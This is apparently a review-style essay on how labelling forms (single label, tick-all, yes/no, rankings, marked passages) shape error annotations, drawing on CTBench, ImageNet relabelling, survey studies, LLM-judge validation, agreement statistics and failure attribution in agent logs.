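In one CTBench task, a computer can't reach an address because two ports on the same device are off. An agent that reports only one of them scores 100% for the kind of fault and 50% for the location, and fails the task. Port shutdowns are common in the benchmark, with 60 across 28 tasks. On those tasks, the best agent averaged 79% for the kind of fault but got only 7% of them completely right. Scoring only the kind of fault would have made the agent seem far more capable.

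When Yan and colleagues analysed why agents failed, they gave each failure only one label. Three experts chose it using a fixed order of priority: no usable answer, a missing cause, a superfluous cause, the wrong kind of fault and, finally, the wrong device or part. One agent reported a superfluous cause and also placed a fault on the wrong firewall, but the label "superfluous cause" recorded only the first mistake.

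The priority rule makes the counts less reliable for lower-priority labels. For the best agent's 66 failures, the counts in order of priority were 1, 28, 1, 23 and 13. The count of 28 missing causes is almost complete, because only an unusable answer takes precedence over a missing cause. The last label, for a wrong device or part, was given to 13 answers, but another 52 with higher-priority labels could contain the same mistake, so the true number could be anywhere from 13 to 65. The labels don't affect the benchmark scores, and a fixed order makes them easier to reproduce, but a developer who used them to choose what to repair could badly underestimate the number of wrong devices or parts.

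### What a single injected fault leaves out

Another way to test a diagnostic agent is to take a healthy system, break one thing on purpose and ask the agent to find it. The researchers then know the correct answer for certain, which is rare with real incidents. But because there is only one fault to find, the test can't distinguish an agent that looks for further causes from one that stops at the first.

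An agent that always finds exactly one true cause would get 100% on a benchmark with single faults but at most 52% on CTBench, where only 66 of the 126 tasks have one cause. This is an extreme case, and Yan and colleagues don't report accuracy by number of causes, so the effect on real agents is unclear. Injecting the same faults separately and in pairs, then comparing the results, would test this directly.

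Artificial faults may also differ from real ones in how visible they are. El Emam and Wieczorek preferred real defects for their agreement study because planted ones might be easier or harder to classify. In 19 CTBench tasks, agents couldn't see direct evidence of the fault and had to infer it. When they were given that evidence, the best agent's success rate rose from 37% to 74%. Two other agents also improved, and the fourth stayed at 74%. A benchmark that gives agents a full view of the system could therefore overstate how well they would do in practice, even if it includes multiple faults.

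### Ranked hypotheses

In real incidents, investigators often can't tell which of several explanations is true. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, built a system for Volvo's driverless mining trucks that returns a ranked list of possible causes. Several AI analysts examine an incident separately, using different methods. For example, one traces the code, while another uses the five whys alongside other techniques. If the person who reported the incident suspected a cause, the system shows that theory to only one analyst, so it can't bias the others. The system merges similar hypotheses and ranks them partly by how many analysts reached each one.

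The system included the faulty file among its top three hypotheses for 10 of 12 past incidents, compared with 8 for a single agent that also gave three hypotheses. The system's median cost per incident was $8.69, and the single agent's was $0.94. A difference of two incidents could easily be chance, and the larger budget may have helped. The benefit of keeping a list is clearer within the system's own results. Its first hypothesis identified the faulty file in only 8 incidents, so a form that allowed one answer would have left out the faulty file in two of the ten.

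In one of those two, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp and, in some repeated runs, drove onto it. The person who reported the problem blamed the speed control. The truck had briefly gone too fast, which switched off its search for terrain it couldn't drive on, so it didn't detect the edge. Only one analyst worked this out, so the hypothesis ranked third. All three of the single agent's hypotheses followed the reporter's mistaken theory.

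The hypotheses in a ranked list are rival explanations, whereas the causes in a CTBench answer are all true together. A form that accepts several labels needs to specify which of these it wants. Otherwise, an annotator who ticks two boxes could mean that both errors occurred or that it was unclear which one did, and nobody could tell which was meant afterwards.

Even when given a list of hypotheses, people may disagree about whether it contains the right answer. Two Volvo engineers who could see the actual fixes judged the top three hypotheses for each incident. One accepted at least one hypothesis in nine incidents, and the other did so in four. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.33 for individual hypotheses. The stricter engineer accepted nothing that the other rejected, so they differed mainly in how much an explanation had to get right.

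The engineers agreed more about the system's timeline of events for each incident. Both thought it at least narrowed the search to the right area in eight of the 12 cases. In two of those eight, neither engineer accepted any of the hypotheses, so a record of only the diagnosis would have left out the timeline, which was the useful part.

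## Choosing between one label, several labels and a yes or no for each

Response formats differ in how much work they require and in what a blank means. The table shows six of them applied to the chatbot's answer about the Suez Canal, which gave a wrong date, cited no source and contained a broken table.

| Format | Record for the Suez answer | What a missing label can mean | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
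| One label | Wrong fact | No such error, or one that lost out to the wrong fact | Masked errors |
| All that apply | Wrong fact, missed instruction, bad formatting | No such error, or the annotator stopped early | Reading the whole list |
| Yes or no for each | Three yeses, and a no for every other category | Unanswered, since "no" is a separate answer | One decision per category |
| Primary label with secondary ones | Wrong fact first, the other two as secondary | Same as for "all that apply" | Choosing the primary label |
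| Ranking | Wrong fact, missed instruction, bad formatting, in that order | No such error, or no room in the ranking | Comparing errors with each other |
| Marked passages with reasons | "1859" and the table, each with a comment | No fault, or none worth marking | Close reading, and sorting the comments |

Assume-negative training treats a blank as evidence that an error is absent, but the strength of that evidence depends on the form. On a one-label form, an annotator who labels the factual error can't also label the broken table, so the blank next to "bad formatting" is almost no evidence that the formatting was fine. A blank on a tick-all form is stronger evidence, though the annotator may have stopped after the first error or two. An explicit "no" is stronger still, provided that the annotator checked for that error.

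Annotators can choose a primary label and add secondary ones, much as a death certificate lists an underlying cause and contributing conditions. The secondary labels remain available for training. A ranking contains more detail, but it forces annotators to order errors that may be equally serious, and it doesn't show whether the third error is serious or trivial. Marking passages shows where each fault is, but an omission such as a missing source has no passage to mark, so the form needs a separate place to record it.

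### Ticking boxes or answering yes and no

Survey researchers have compared tick-all lists with yes/no questions since at least 1994. *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys* (Smyth, Dillman and colleagues, 2006) tested both formats in three surveys of Washington State University students, with between 1,800 and 3,045 respondents each and 128 response options in total. Students selected an average of 3.6 options in the tick-all format and 4.5 in the yes/no format, a quarter more, according to the review *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items*. The researchers attributed this to yes/no questions making people think about each item. Smyth, Christian and Dillman (2008) found that the yes/no format worked similarly by telephone and on the web.

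The size of the effect varies widely. MeasuringU's *Comparing Select-All-That-Apply with Two Yes/No Item Formats* reports differences below 2% when the yes/no items were together in a grid. When each item was a separate question, the differences were 3.1% in MeasuringU's own survey, 7.3% in a Pew study and 24% in Nicolaas, Campanelli and colleagues' *Revisiting "yes/no" versus "check all that apply"*.

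MeasuringU gives a difference of only 0.8% for the student surveys, probably because it divides the gap of 0.9 selections by all 128 options. Comparing the two selection counts directly gives the increase of a quarter, which is a better measure of how many labels a tick-all form loses.

Lau and Kennedy's *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply* (2019), the Pew study, mainly used two waves of a US panel, each with more than 4,500 respondents. It led the Pew Research Center to use yes/no questions in its online surveys whenever possible, even though they need more screens and take longer to answer.

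Some people may say yes out of habit, so more selections don't prove that the answers are more accurate. Pew concluded that the answers were more accurate, but a labelling team can check this for its own form by having experts label a sample.

### Five versions of one labelling form

Annotators judge other people's text rather than report their own experiences, so the survey results might not apply to them. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested this with 3,000 tweets. They randomly assigned each of 917 annotators to one of five versions of a form for marking hate speech and offensive language. Annotators could give a tweet both labels, which an earlier project using the same tweets had not allowed. Three annotators labelled each tweet in each version.

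| Version of the form | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

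Annotators using the tick-all version marked hate speech 5% to 20% less often than those using the other versions, and offensive language 5% to 13% less often. In the versions where annotators went through all the tweets twice, they used each label less often when it came second. Kern and colleagues suspect fatigue, which would also affect the last categories on a long yes/no form.

The format also affected models trained on the labels. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model often used for classification, on each of the five datasets and tested each resulting model on labels from all five. For offensive language, the model trained on tick-all labels had the lowest balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on tweets with and without the label), at 77.2%, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. Most of the test labels came from the other four versions, which may have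 put the tick-all model at a disadvantage, although models generally did no better on labels from their own version. For hate speech, the tick-all model was in the middle of the range.

Kern and colleagues can't tell why annotators ticked fewer labels. Annotators may have stopped after one label that seemed good enough. The hate speech button always came first, which may have influenced their choices, and seeing both categories together may have made the difference between them seem more important. The researchers don't recommend any one version and suggest using several in the same project.

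### ImageNet's single labels

ImageNet is a collection of photos, each with one of 1,000 labels, that researchers have used for over a decade to train and test image classifiers. ImageNet's makers searched the internet for a category such as "ox" and asked annotators to confirm that each photo showed one. As *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out, the annotators only checked the proposed label rather than choosing among all that applied. If the photo also showed a barn, they weren't asked about it. The recorded label therefore depends on the search term, which may not describe the most prominent object.

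For *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled the 50,000 ImageNet images that researchers use for testing. Annotators couldn't consider 1,000 categories for every image, so six classifiers together proposed about seven labels per image. When all the classifiers agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it. For the remaining 24,889 images, five annotators answered yes, no or maybe to every proposed label, and a statistical model combined their answers according to how reliable each annotator seemed. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, and the other images had no acceptable label.

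Beyer and colleagues then counted a model's answer as correct if it matched any of an image's new labels. The original ImageNet labels scored 90.0% by this measure, and two models did slightly better. Progress also looked slower, because an extra point of accuracy on the old labels corresponded to 0.86 points on the new ones among weaker models but only 0.51 among stronger models.

Part of the reason is that the models had learned which of several correct labels the people who built ImageNet tended to choose. Most photos labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor and a keyboard. A model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the original label for 29.9% of these photos, but two of the best models matched it for 71.1%. A reward model could learn an annotator's priority rule in the same way.

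Single labels made training worse too. Beyer and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to treat each category as a separate yes/no question. With long training, this raised its accuracy on the original test labels from 75.9% to 76.9%. Also removing training images with doubtful labels raised it to 78.5%.

*Re-labeling ImageNet* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2021) added labels to the training images instead. Five experts had needed more than three months to give 2,000 images multiple labels, and the training set has 1.28 million images. The paper therefore used a stronger classifier to label each region of every image. Training on these labels raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 77.5% to 78.9%.

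To find out why, they tested the two changes separately. Several labels per image without locations gave 78.5% accuracy, and a single label per region gave 78.4%. When the stronger classifier supplied just one label for the whole image, accuracy stayed at 77.5%, so the gain depended on the richer format. Label quality also mattered, as a weaker classifier's labels reduced accuracy to 76.1%.

The labelling classifier was itself trained on single labels. Yun and colleagues explain that if half of a set of similar photos have one label and half have another, a model does best by giving each label a 50% chance, so it can recover both. This works only if the recorded label varies across similar photos. If every photo of an ox and a barn were labelled "ox", training on those photos would not teach the model to predict "barn" for them.

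### How hard should annotators look?

Four relabelling projects estimated that between 11.0% and 21.6% of ImageNet test images need several labels. In a later paper, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) put the share at 33.3% and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. They attribute their higher share of multi-label images to their first instructions, which told annotators to label every object they could find. Annotators zoomed in on objects a few dozen pixels wide that were recognisable only from context, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The team then told annotators to label only objects that stand out at first sight.

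Even so, annotators marked as "dominant" the objects that a viewer would notice immediately. This is a version of the primary-label format, but an image can have several dominant objects or none, so annotators don't have to break ties.

Estimates for ImageNetV2, a newer test set modelled on the original, also vary. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) found several valid labels for about 48% of ImageNetV2 images, compared with 16% in the original set. An earlier study of 1,000 images found a much smaller gap, with 34.4% for ImageNetV2 and 30.0% for the original.

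Error taxonomies also need a threshold for which errors to report. If one annotator reports every misplaced comma and another reports only errors that would bother a reader, their counts will partly measure how thorough they are.

Under the new labels, the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, gained only 0.05 points. The old labels had therefore exaggerated the gap between them. Some of the gain is automatic, though, because a model has more ways to be right when an image has several correct labels.

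### AI annotators and lists of labels

Language models also have trouble with multiple labels. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on multiple-choice questions with at least two correct answers. The best model, OpenAI's o3, selected exactly the right set for 41.8% of the questions, compared with 18% for people without expert knowledge. Most models selected too few options. GPT-4.1 selected almost the right number on average, but exactly the right number for only 46% of the questions. Newer models may do better.

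Much of the models' difficulty was in deciding how many answers to select. When the researchers told three of the models how many answers were correct, the average share of fully correct sets rose from 33% to 54%. Nobody can give annotators that number when they label real errors.

Telling the models to consider each option in turn didn't help. Xu and colleagues also tried asking seven small models a separate yes/no question about each option, which took about nine times as many model runs as a single question. Six models got more sets completely right, three of them by less than two points. The seventh selected far too many options, finding 90% of the correct ones, but only 40% of its selections were correct. All seven models did better than with yes/no questions when they picked one option at a time, with each pick removed from the list, until they chose "none of the above" or passed a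 confidence threshold. This also took about 64% fewer runs than the yes/no questions.

A language model writes its labels one after another. In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) found that the Llama 3 models they studied usually gave one label nearly all of the probability at each step. When the models labelled emotions in tweets, the second most probable label at the first step was not the next one they wrote in 48% to 69% of cases. A developer therefore can't save money by asking for one label and treating the runner-up as the second.

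Ma and colleagues also asked a model whether each label was reasonable, one at a time. This greatly reduced confident mistakes but had a mixed effect on the F1 score, which rose from 0.39 to 0.43 on a dataset of emotions and fell from 0.59 to 0.51 on one of moral judgments. The examples in the prompt also had a large influence. The model gave several labels more often when more of the examples had several. A prompt in which every example has one error is likely to produce records with one error.

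When an AI annotator has to choose a single option, the order of the list can affect its choice. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) found that models favoured certain positions, and that removing the letters in front of the options reduced this for most of them. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through positions A to D and found that some models avoided D. Overall accuracy barely changed, because the original questions already spread the correct answers fairly evenly over the four positions. In an error taxonomy with a fixed order, a model that avoids the last option would consistently underuse the same category. Shuffling the categories for each output would spread the bias evenly across them.

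AI annotators can also remind people of labels they may have overlooked. Volkov and colleagues report that when GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators on a set of difficult images, the annotators accepted its label in about half of the cases. The team now shows annotators suggestions from AI models, but acknowledges that these may influence the labels.

### A verdict on every error type

Pugachev, Fenogenova and colleagues' *REPA* (2025) presents a Russian dataset with a format close to yes/no questions. Annotators compared two chatbot answers to each of 1,003 requests on ten error types, including factuality, repetition and refusal. For each type they chose between "Response A is better", "Response B is better", "Both are good" and "Both are bad", and then gave an overall verdict in the same way. Because each type has its own verdict, a factual error can't mask a repetition. But "Response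 A is better" doesn't mean that A is free of the error. If one answer dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1859 and the other to 1789, the first may be better on factuality even though both are wrong.

At least two of the three annotators agreed on 89.3% of the factuality verdicts and on all of the verdicts about refusals and contradictions. Chance could account for some of this agreement, since three people choosing among four answers at random would produce a majority 62.5% of the time. Errors such as refusals may also be so rare that almost every verdict was "Both are good".

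AI judges scored much lower on the rare types. Pugachev and colleagues tested eight judges on cases where all three people had agreed. Without examples in the prompt, the best score was 52% for factuality, but only 5.5% for contradictions and 5.9% for refusals (macro F1, which averages over the possible answers). If people had mostly answered "Both are good", the judges must often have reported a problem where the people saw none.

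### Marked passages with reasons

For *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had annotators highlight the passages they liked or disliked in pairs of long answers. The annotators ticked reasons for each passage, could add a comment, and then chose the better answer. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked passages per answer and gave 3.8 reasons per passage.

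All this took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for just choosing the better answer, because annotators had to read both answers carefully in either case.

Agreement on the exact passages and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this doesn't mean the annotators disagreed, because nobody had asked them to mark every fault, and they might have accepted each other's marks if asked. A developer who treated unmarked passages as a "no" would therefore train on many false negatives.

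The researchers avoided this by using only the marked passages. They had Llama-3.1-8B, the small model that wrote the answers, rewrite one disliked passage at a time, then trained it to prefer each new version to the one before. In human comparisons, the resulting model had an Elo rating (a score based on wins and losses) of 1634, compared with 1465 for a model trained on the annotators' choices between whole answers. That 169-point gap means it would win about 73% of the time, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points, so the true advantage could be tiny. Most of the gap remained when both models had the same number of training pairs, with the first model rated 1620. The researchers didn't test marked passages without the reasons, so it's unclear how much the reasons contributed.

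### The case against asking for more

The relative effort a richer form adds depends mostly on how long the annotator spends reading. Ticking a few more boxes adds little work for someone who spends seven minutes on two long answers. For a chatbot user who clicks a thumbs-down button, ten yes/no questions would take far longer than the click, and many users would probably give up.

False labels are a more serious objection, especially for rare errors. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 answers contain a dangerous instruction, and that annotators find all 10 but also wrongly say yes for 2% of the others. That adds about 20 false labels, so two-thirds of the answers marked as dangerous would be harmless. A one-label form would produce fewer false labels if annotators used their only label for the error they were surest of.

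Agreement scores also tend to be lower for rare categories. In the experiment by Kern and colleagues, the majority labels from different versions of the form agreed less on hate speech (alpha of 0.48 to 0.60) than on offensive language, which was about twice as common (0.63 to 0.74). Hate speech may be harder to judge, but rarity by itself also lowers these scores. If two annotators each mark 4 of 100 answers and have 2 in common, they agree on 96 answers, but their kappa is only 0.48. A team that drops every category with a low kappa could lose the rare errors it most needs to know about.

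An option that takes less work is to check the rare labels. In the example of the dangerous instructions, a second annotator would need to read only about 30 of the 1,000 answers to find most of the false alarms.

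## Telling real disagreement from disagreement made by the form

Two annotators with the same opinion of an answer may label it differently if the form accepts only one label, so agreement can be low even when nobody has made a mistake. To raise agreement, a team may need to retrain its annotators, rewrite its taxonomy or change its form, depending on why the annotators disagree.

### Four sources of disagreement

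Two annotators could give the Suez answer different labels for any of these reasons:

| Source | What happened | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless error | One annotator skimmed the answer and missed the wrong date | The annotator admits the mistake after a second look | Shorter sessions and spot checks |
| Unclear definitions | Both noticed the missing source, but one called it a missed instruction and the other a factual error | They describe the same fault but name it differently | Clearer definitions and more examples |
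| Different views | One thought the broken table made the answer useless, and the other found it readable | Each rejects the other's label | A decision on which view to adopt, or a record of both |
| Different picks | Both saw all three errors, but one picked the date and the other the table | Each accepts the other's label | A form that accepts several labels |

Asking annotators to label the same answer again isn't enough to tell real disagreement from disagreement made by the form. An annotator who picks at random from three reasonable labels will often pick a different one the second time, which looks like carelessness. The team also has to ask whether the first label was wrong.

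Statistical methods can run into the same problem. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats a label as an imperfect measurement. In the basic version of its framework, a label can differ from the truth because of the item's difficulty, a lasting tendency in the annotator, or a momentary lapse. An annotator without medical knowledge who repeatedly rejects a true claim about vitamin D has a lasting tendency. One who gives two different answers about whether Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth has had a lapse.

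When the form forces annotators to pick one cause, one who always picks the date over the table could seem to have a lasting tendency, and one who picks at random could seem to have frequent lapses. A team that analysed one-label data this way might replace annotators who had done nothing wrong.

### From an opinion to a recorded label

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, include the forced pick in their model of annotation. For each item, the model has three parts:

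- The response-set distribution, θ*, is the share of annotators who would accept each combination of labels if they worked carefully.
- The error matrix, E, contains the probability that an annotator who would accept one combination reports another, for example because they overlooked something.
- The forced-choice matrix, F, contains the probability that an annotator picks each single label from the combination they would report.

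Applying the two matrices in turn gives O, the distribution of the labels on the form:

O = F(Eθ*)

Suppose 100 annotators label the Suez answer using a form that accepts only one of two labels, "factual error" or "bad formatting". All 100 consider the date an error. Seventy would also object to the table, but ten of them overlook it, so 60 would tick both labels if they could. Of those 60, 50 pick "factual error".

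| Stage | Factual error only | Bad formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful opinion (θ*) | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| After oversights (Eθ*) | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Label on the form (O) | 90 | 10 | Not possible |

Seventy annotators would object to the table, but only 10 formatting labels are recorded. Of the 60 missing labels, 10 are missing because of oversights and 50 because the form allowed only one cause and the annotators picked another. More careful annotators would therefore recover at most 10 of them.

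The calculation doesn't work in reverse. The same 90 and 10 would result if all 100 annotators accepted both labels and nine in ten picked the factual error, even though nobody disagreed. They would also result from real disagreement, if 90 annotators saw only a factual error and 10 saw only bad formatting. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without careless errors, single labels determine the response sets only if the form has a separate option for every possible response set.

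For a yes/no question, a form can add one option, "maybe", and tell annotators to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. The number of combinations grows quickly with more labels. A taxonomy of ten errors has 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 possible non-empty response sets, so a list of ten checkboxes is far more practical than a separate option for each set.

The model can't distinguish unclear definitions from different views, because both affect θ*. It also assumes that all annotators with the same response set have the same probability of picking a given label for an item, but real annotators may have individual habits.

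### Reading an agreement score

Forced picks can also distort agreement coefficients. Kappa compares the observed agreement, p, with the agreement expected by chance, c:

kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Suppose a person and an AI judge label the same items. Both see errors A and B in the same 60% of the items and only A in the rest, so their response sets are identical. When both errors are present, the person picks A 90% of the time and the judge 20% of the time, independently of each other.

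On the items with both errors, they both pick A in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases and both pick B in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%, so they agree 26% of the time. They always agree on the other items, so overall agreement is 0.6 × 26% + 40% = 55.6%.

Chance agreement depends on how often the person and the judge use each label. The person picks A for 94% of items and the judge picks it for 52%. If they chose labels at random at these rates, they would agree on 0.94 × 0.52 + 0.06 × 0.48 = 51.8% of items. Kappa is therefore (0.556 − 0.518) / (1 − 0.518), or about 0.08. Most developers would reject the judge on this evidence, although it detects exactly what the person detects.

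The counts of B are misleading too. B is present in 60% of the items, but the person records it in 6% and the judge in 48%. The judge's count is much closer to the truth, yet it looks eight times too high if the person's labels are taken as correct.

Even annotators who have the same habits as well as the same opinions can get very different scores:

| Pair of annotators | Same label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
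| The person and the judge | 55.6% | 0.08 |
| Two people who both pick A 90% of the time | 89.2% | 0.04 |
| Two judges that both pick A 20% of the time | 80.8% | 0.62 |
| Any two annotators who always pick A | 100% | Undefined |

All four pairs have identical response sets. The two people agree on far more items than the person and the judge do, but their kappa is lower because they use A so often that chance alone would produce almost all of their agreement.

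The last pair of annotators follows a shared priority rule that puts A first, so they agree on every item but never record B. Kappa is undefined because chance agreement is also 100%, which makes the formula zero divided by zero. If 10% of the items had only a third error, C, instead of only A, both annotators would record A for 90% of the items and C for the other 10%. Kappa would then be 1, even though they still would never record B.

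High agreement is therefore not evidence that each failure has only one cause. Training annotators better on the priority rule would raise kappa further without recovering any of the missing labels.

Collecting more single labels doesn't solve the problem either. If 100 people labelled each item that has both errors, about 90 would pick A, and if the judge labelled it 100 times, it would pick A about 20 times. The two distributions would be precise but still different, while a measure that compares response sets would show no difference.

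Agreement among several AI judges needs similar caution, because the judges may share habits or make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studies this dependence. If nine equally reliable judges made errors with a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average would be only as reliable as that of 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent judges.

The paper also tests a method that makes a judge choose between two answers by comparing the probabilities the judge gives to each verdict. Only 0.15% of judgments were ties, because even a tiny difference in probability counts as a vote. A tally of these votes can't distinguish a clear preference from near indifference.

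### Choosing an AI judge on single labels

Developers usually choose an AI judge by checking how well its labels match people's. Guerdan and colleagues tested this practice on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models. Judges chosen by comparing single labels performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by comparing response sets, which include every label a rater considers reasonable.

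The researchers measured performance at deciding which outputs to block and at estimating how many outputs have a property such as toxicity. In both tasks, an output counts as having the property if the share of annotators who include that label in their response sets reaches a threshold set by the developer. With a threshold of 50%, the Suez answer counts as having bad formatting, because 70 of the 100 annotators would accept that label. On the one-label form, only 10 chose it, so the answer would pass.

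The researchers had each judge answer repeatedly in both formats to find out how it handles doubtful cases. They then calculated how often a judge that answered negatively on the one-label form would also have accepted the positive answer. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered eight models, this share ranged from about 10% to 53% for judgments of whether a text was fluent. Two judges could therefore have similar opinions of a text and still give different answers on the one-label form.

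In that version, choosing the wrong judge for the fluency task added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent texts. In an example from Guerdan's guide to the paper's code, OpenAI's o3-mini is the best judge, but the usual single-label method ranks it fourth.

The 31% is a maximum, and it depends partly on simulation. The existing human data contained only single labels, so the researchers didn't know which other labels people would have accepted. They tried a range of assumptions based on how the judges behaved. The experiments show how badly the usual method can fail if people behave as assumed, but not how often it fails with real annotators.

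In the earlier version, agreement measures based on majority labels, such as kappa, led to worse choices even when few people would have accepted a second answer. The best measure based on the full distribution of single labels did almost as well as response sets until about 20% to 30% of people would have accepted a second answer. A team whose annotators rarely hesitate between labels may therefore lose little by using single labels, provided it keeps all of them rather than just the majority label.

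Teams that already have one-label data don't need to start again. Guerdan and colleagues used 100 items that had both forced-choice answers and response sets to estimate the forced-choice matrix, then applied it to the rest of the data. The judges they chose this way were almost as good as those chosen with complete response sets. An error taxonomy would probably need more than 100 items, because the experiments used simple scales and a taxonomy has many more combinations of labels.

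If a team can't collect new answers, the guide recommends comparing the full distributions of labels using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. This comparison makes better use of the single labels but can't recover the combinations of causes behind them.

One objection to response sets is that annotators might tick every option and make the labels useless. The guide answers that a forced pick only hides this uncertainty, while a threshold lets the developer decide how to handle it. The guide also suggests that response sets may take less effort than a forced pick when there are only two or three options, but more when there are many. This is a guess, and it leaves open how much effort response sets would take with a long error taxonomy.

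The guide also reports that hastily collected response sets are good enough for ranking judges, because every judge is scored against the same human errors. This seems less safe if the errors follow a pattern. For example, if people routinely overlook broken tables, a judge that also overlooks them could rank above one that notices them.

### Disagreement as information

Researchers long treated disagreement between annotators as noise and removed it by taking the majority label. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in 2015 that such disagreement is often legitimate. In 2022, Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation" for differences between plausible labels, as distinct from mistakes such as misclicks or misread instructions.

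Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, go further and argue that datasets should preserve this variation for its own sake, because it reflects the range of human values. They cite Zhang and colleagues, who found disagreement in more than 30% of the examples in two datasets of preferences between AI answers. Fewer than a quarter of those cases were purely annotation errors.

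Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the form. Annotators who consider two answers equally good but have to choose one often choose differently, and this doesn't reflect a difference in values. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank discuss such ties separately from human label variation.

They want dataset makers to publish every annotator's label. The makers of HelpSteer2, one of the two datasets, first released only average scores but eventually published the individual labels. This preserves differences between people, but not the several labels that one person would accept. To preserve both, a team has to ask each annotator for a response set and keep each annotator's answers separate.

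Sometimes a team needs a single decision. For those cases, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank point to courts, which issue one binding ruling but also record dissenting opinions. An error record can similarly have one primary label and keep the others as secondary labels.

### When disagreement is only noise

Some researchers treat disagreement mainly as noise rather than as information. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) cites Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009) as an example. The 2025 paper doesn't assume either view in advance, which seems sensible because the answer depends on the task.

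People almost always agree on some tasks. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two AI judges on 300 generated answers and reported an average pairwise correlation of 0.967 between the ratings of nine people. If a judge's ratings differ greatly from theirs, disagreement among people is unlikely to be the reason.

When annotators disagree, asking for their reasons can help separate mistakes from valid alternatives. The VariErr dataset does this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators explained their labels, and *EVADE* (2025) describes a second round in which they judged whether the explanations supported the labels. A label without a valid explanation is probably a mistake, but if two different labels each have one, both are probably reasonable.

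A team could use a similar second round for error labels, showing annotators the labels and reasons others gave and asking whether they would accept them too. If most would, the original disagreement came mainly from the form.

Annotators on VariErr also have recognisable habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports only moderate agreement between the four annotators, with kappas of 0.31 to 0.41. One chose "neutral" most often, and another chose "contradiction" most often. The researchers then removed much of the information about the sentences and trained a classifier to identify who wrote each label and its explanation. The classifier was right 57.3% of the time from one annotation and 96.4% from the average of 50, compared with 25% for guessing.

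Random noise would not produce such a consistent pattern. But the classifier could also use writing style, such as the length of an explanation, so 96.4% overstates how distinctive the labels are. The results also cast doubt on the assumption, in the model of Guerdan and colleagues, that everyone picks from a response set in the same way. A team that estimates the forced-choice matrix should check whether it differs much between annotators.

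*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* compares people's and models' errors on ordered scales, so its method suits severity ratings better than error categories. If people make a certain kind of error in a share h of cases and the model makes it in a share m, the method attributes m × h/(h + m) to the task and the rest of m to the model.

This formula can attribute too many errors to the model. If people and the model both make the error in 20% of cases, it attributes 10 percentage points to the task and 10 to the model, even though the model did no worse than people. The split is more useful for comparing tasks or models than for deciding how many errors were caused by the model itself.

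Consistency doesn't prove that a label is valid, either. An annotator who misunderstands "missed instruction" may apply it wrongly every time, and so seem to have a stable point of view. Asking for the reason behind the label, rather than for the label again, would reveal the misunderstanding.

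## Naming the one decisive error in an agent's run

When an AI agent fails at a long task, the developer needs to know what to fix. Failure attribution means naming the step that made the run fail and, if several agents worked together, the agent that took it. People or LLM judges do this by reading the log, which records the agents' messages and tool calls. Some logs have more than 100 steps, and an early mistake can lead to many later ones, so an annotator who must name one step often has several reasonable choices.

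### One run, several decisive errors

Suppose a user asks a team of agents for a company's revenue in 2025:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The planner asks the browser agent to find the figure in the company's 2025 annual report |
| 2 | The browser agent reads only the web page about the report and returns without the figure |
| 3 | The planner notices and asks the file agent to download the report |
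| 4 | The file agent downloads it, but opens the 2024 report from the same folder |
| 5 | The checker, whose job is to confirm the year, approves the figure without looking |
| 6 | The planner gives the user the 2024 figure |

Steps 2, 4 and 5 contain mistakes. Which of them an annotator should name depends on the definition:

| Definition | Step | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest mistake whose correction would have reversed the failure | 2 | Browser agent |
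| First failure the agents never recovered from | 4 | File agent |
| First step at which failure became inevitable | 5 | Checker |
| Every mistake | 2, 4 and 5 | All three |

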